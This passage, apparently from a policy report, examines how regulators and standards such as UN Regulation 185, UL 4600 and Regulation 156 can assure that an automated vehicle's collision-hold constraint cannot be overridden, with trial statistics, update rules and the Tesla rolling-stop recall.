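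A June 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers describe how each feature responds to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy and diversity of systems. A separate monitor would appear in that description. Manufacturers would also document the limits of each simulation tool. These limits matter for Example C because a simulator that treats the car as a rigid box cannot show what an accelerometer measures when a bumper crumples.

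The regulation also requires an audited safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes. According to UN News, this system must cover the full life cycle of the ADS. Sidley says the draft GTR requires periodic independent audits, internal and external. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft doesn't specify how often audits must happen or what qualifications auditors need. Auditors can confirm that staff follow a procedure for changing the monitor's collision threshold, but an audit can't establish that the threshold is right.

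An authority may check the manufacturer's claims with its own tests, which the texts call confirmatory testing. The draft GTR lets each country decide whether to run these tests and does not precisely define the scenarios. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) expects regulators to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis for missing conditions. For a constraint, the authority should run its own tests. An assessor could check much of the table directly with a dummy, a steep ramp and a laptop that sends "drive" commands.

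Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer has to report in three tiers. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) summarises these as prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences, and periodic reports on trends. Above all, an assessor needs to know when a car moves during a hold. If the car injures someone, a report should follow anyway, but if it creeps away after a harmless bump, the movement may not appear in any report.

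In a paper on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International notes that the rules don't require a report when a vehicle reaches its stopped state in an unsafe place. A manufacturer might similarly argue that a car that stopped and then drove off had reached the required state. The Cruise car stopped before it dragged the pedestrian. The safety case should therefore commit the manufacturer to report every movement during a hold, whether or not the regulation requires it.

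Consumer Reports also wants the distance driven with the ADS engaged and a note of any remote assistance. Without the distance, nobody can tell whether five such movements are many or few.

### What UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, covers safety cases for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It contains long lists of hazards and topics that a safety case has to address, so it is useful for finding missing sub-claims. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds on the road. For Example C, the indicator could be the number of movements during a hold, and any value above zero would disprove the claim.

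Indicators for Example A, the following-distance rule, can warn of danger before a crash happens. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October 2026 paper in which the European Commission tested several indicators on driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to help engineers decide what to investigate, but not to prove that a constraint works.

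ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design and validation of automated driving systems. In ISO's draft table of contents, the section on defining acceptable risk comes before the one on safety requirements. A company should follow that order so that it sets its risk threshold before it sees any results.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the data and training behind a learned model. It is most useful for a constraint such as Example B, the school-bus rule, which needs a model to recognise the bus. It adds little for a monitor made of an accelerometer and a few rules, and the assessor should see it as an advantage when a constraint doesn't rely on AI.

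Neither Regulation No. 185 nor any of these three standards requires proof that a constraint is non-overridable. The regulation's general test is the absence of unreasonable risk, which a manufacturer can try to meet without a monitor. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail level for driving performance. The part of ISO 26262 on freedom from interference comes closer to requiring such proof, but it applies only if the manufacturer relies on separation between components.

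The property therefore becomes binding only when the manufacturer includes it in its safety case, where an authority can hold the company to it. A city that wants the property in its taxis should write it into the contract. Even a taxi whose constraint works well may still pose an unreasonable risk, for example if nobody can move it off a tram line after a light bump.

In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers, lawyers, regulators and the public need a shared understanding of "safety" and "risk" to set expectations of one another. An engineer who reads "safe" as "the monitor always brakes" and an official who reads it as "few people get hurt" can approve the same statement but understand it differently.

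### What 3,000 clean trials support

Suppose a constraint fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that n independent trials contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, and for a large n it is about

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, a manufacturer can therefore claim at most that the constraint fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.74/n, or 1 in 630, so the company can't dismiss the failure as a fluke and keep the better figure.

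In Example C, each trial is a collision. A fleet with 300 minor collisions a year would take ten years to reach 3,000, and the software would change many times before then. So most of the trials have to come from simulators and test tracks, where the manufacturer usually picks the scenarios. Relying on these tests weakens the bound in several ways.

The trials may not be independent. If the manufacturer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each in a simulator that always gives the same result, it has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

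The scenarios may also omit some kinds of collision. Suppose they represent 90 per cent of collisions on the road, and the other 10 per cent, such as a wheel rolling over someone's foot, are untested. The tests put no limit on failures in the untested part, so the overall bound is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10 per cent. Running the same scenarios another million times would barely lower it.

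Finally, the manufacturer may test many versions and submit the one that passes. If 20 versions each fail on average once in 1,000 trials, the chance that at least one completes 3,000 trials without a failure is 64 per cent. An authority can reduce this problem by choosing the test scenarios itself after the manufacturer has frozen the software, and by requiring the manufacturer to report the results of every run.

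Random trials are a poor way to look for a bypass. If the car always ignores the hold in diagnostic mode but never otherwise, 3,000 trials outside that mode would miss the fault, while an engineer with the wiring diagram may find it in an afternoon.

### Cybersecurity and software updates

The manufacturer can still change a constraint that the driving software cannot, and two UN regulations of 2021 govern how it protects and uses that access. Regulation No. 155 requires a cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer has to identify the threats to a vehicle type, including attacks on its updates, and show how it deals with them. In Example C, this covers the thief who uses a stolen signing key to send every car a monitor that never applies the brakes, but not the manufacturer's own engineers when they properly sign a bad update.

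Regulation No. 156, which covers those engineers, requires a software update management system with records that identify each version of the relevant software. Before each release, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects an approved system or changes a legally defined function. Authorities audit the management systems under both regulations, and the resulting certificates last at most three years.

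A vehicle's software identification number (RXSWIN) links its software to its approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R157SWIN identifies the software relevant to automated lane keeping. An inspector can read the number and compare it with the approval documents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 01 series of amendments to Regulation No. 156 makes these numbers mandatory for updates to registered vehicles. UN experts adopted further amendments on software identification in September 2026, so a specification should name the series of amendments it uses.

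Software can change while its software identification number stays the same. Under the original text of Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer has to change the number when an update leads to an extended or new approval. A retrained model can keep the old number if the manufacturer decides that it doesn't affect the approval. The assessor should also ask for a cryptographic hash of the monitor's code and settings. This short fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character.

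The manufacturer first judges whether an update affects what the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can extend the approval, with or without more tests, or require a new one. No UN rule sets a percentage of changed code above which a new approval is necessary, and such a rule would work badly because changing one number can disable a monitor. It makes more sense to ask which sub-claims the update affects. The following responses for Example C are recommendations.

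| Change | Sub-claims to check again | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New passenger display on a separate computer | None, if the separation holds | Record the assessment |
| Retrained driving model, same monitor | Timing, if they share a processor; inputs, if the model's output has a new format | Repeat those tests and the tests of the whole vehicle; notify the authority |
| New parking mode | Bypass | Trace every connection again; seek an extension |
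| Higher collision threshold | All, because the constraint itself has changed | Submit a new claim with new evidence |
| New person or self-check that can release the hold | Alteration and inputs | Revise the priority table; seek an extension |

With a separate monitor, engineers can retrain the driving model without redoing their evidence on bypass and alteration, as long as the monitor and its connections stay the same. They still need to repeat the driving tests, because a worse planner makes the whole vehicle riskier. Without a monitor, the assessor has to judge the retrained model itself. Japan's paper for the October 2026 meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, notes that single learned models are hard to inspect, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators struggle to find the cause of an accident.

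Companies update their software too often for an authority to read everything, so they need an internal rule for approving releases. Favaro proposes criteria for this decision in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* and cautions that they depend on sound safety management. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and delay improvements. That is a fair concern for a wiper fix, but a weak reason to rush a change to the rule that keeps a car from dragging someone.

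### The Tesla rolling-stop recall

In October 2020, Tesla began releasing a version of its Level 2 feature "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" with a setting that allowed rolling stops. At junctions where every road has a stop sign, the car could pass the sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report, the car did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

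Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles after meetings with NHTSA and removed the function with another update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

In this case, people at Tesla had relaxed a traffic rule, and the driving software followed the relaxed version for 15 months without overriding anything. Most of the conditions for not stopping depended on the car's own perception, so a car that failed to detect a pedestrian might not stop. A car that always stops gives her time to get clear even when it has not detected her.

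US law did not require Tesla to get approval before releasing the setting. Under Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer would have to record whether such a change affected an approved function, but the manufacturer would still be the first to judge this. A safety case should therefore list every setting that can relax a constraint, with its approved value and the name of the person who may change it. The assessor can then compare the list with a car bought from a dealer.

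Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, denied there was a safety issue, arguing that the car slowed to about 2 mph and went on only when the way was clear. With enough clean data, a company could build a safety case on that argument, and it might be right about the risk. A fixed test of the traffic rule would have needed only one stop sign and an observer to check whether the car came to a complete stop.

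### Safety cases or fixed tests

Supporters of safety cases think a list of tests cannot keep up with such varied technology. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* describes the new approach as a mix of audits, simulations, track trials and road tests in place of a single driving test. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor-vehicle administrators, supports rules that specify what an ADS must achieve without prescribing its sensors or algorithms. It wants independent reviewers to examine each safety case, companies to update it regularly, and the public to see a summary. Regulators also lack good tests, and NHTSA acknowledged in January 2025 that the data and methods for ADS performance standards did not yet exist.

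Consumer Reports accepts safety cases but fears they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also wants enforceable standards and independent checks of the manufacturer's claims.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants objective, measurable requirements, but for a different reason. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need to know in advance what counts as a pass, and they worry that lawyers will use a vague or absolute duty against them after a crash. But the Alliance opposes reviewing safety cases before deployment, arguing that no country has the technical capacity to review them in the depth the GTR expects.

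HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company, proposed that a British regulator receive a summary report on each safety case, because the full document might be impractical to scrutinise. The company may be right about the regulator's capacity, but a forgotten diagnostic mode is the kind of detail that a summary leaves out. The assessor can read the summary for the vehicle as a whole and insist on the full evidence for the few claims that everything else depends on.

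The two sides also disagree about who should review the safety case. The Alliance would allow reviewers from inside the company if they are separate from the development team. An insider may know about a service tool that an outsider would never find, but an outsider has less to lose by reporting it. It is worth paying for both kinds of reviewer to check a claim that software cannot override a constraint.

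Existing rules mix the two methods. UNECE Regulation No. 157 combines audits, reporting and tests. The European Commission's valet-parking rules list eight places for the test object, including behind a curve and at both ends of a ramp, but let the approval authority set the pass mark.

Fixed tests work better for built-in constraints than for driving as a whole. A regulator could write one for Example C without knowing how the car works inside: "After an impact with a dummy at 5 km/h, the vehicle shall not move more than 10 centimetres in the next ten minutes, while the driving software commands it to proceed." The safety case would still have to show that the result holds in every mode, under any fault and after any update. The usual objection to fixed tests is that manufacturers would tune their cars to pass. That matters less here, provided the authority varies the dummy and the direction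 of impact, because the regulator wants cars tuned to stay still after hitting someone.
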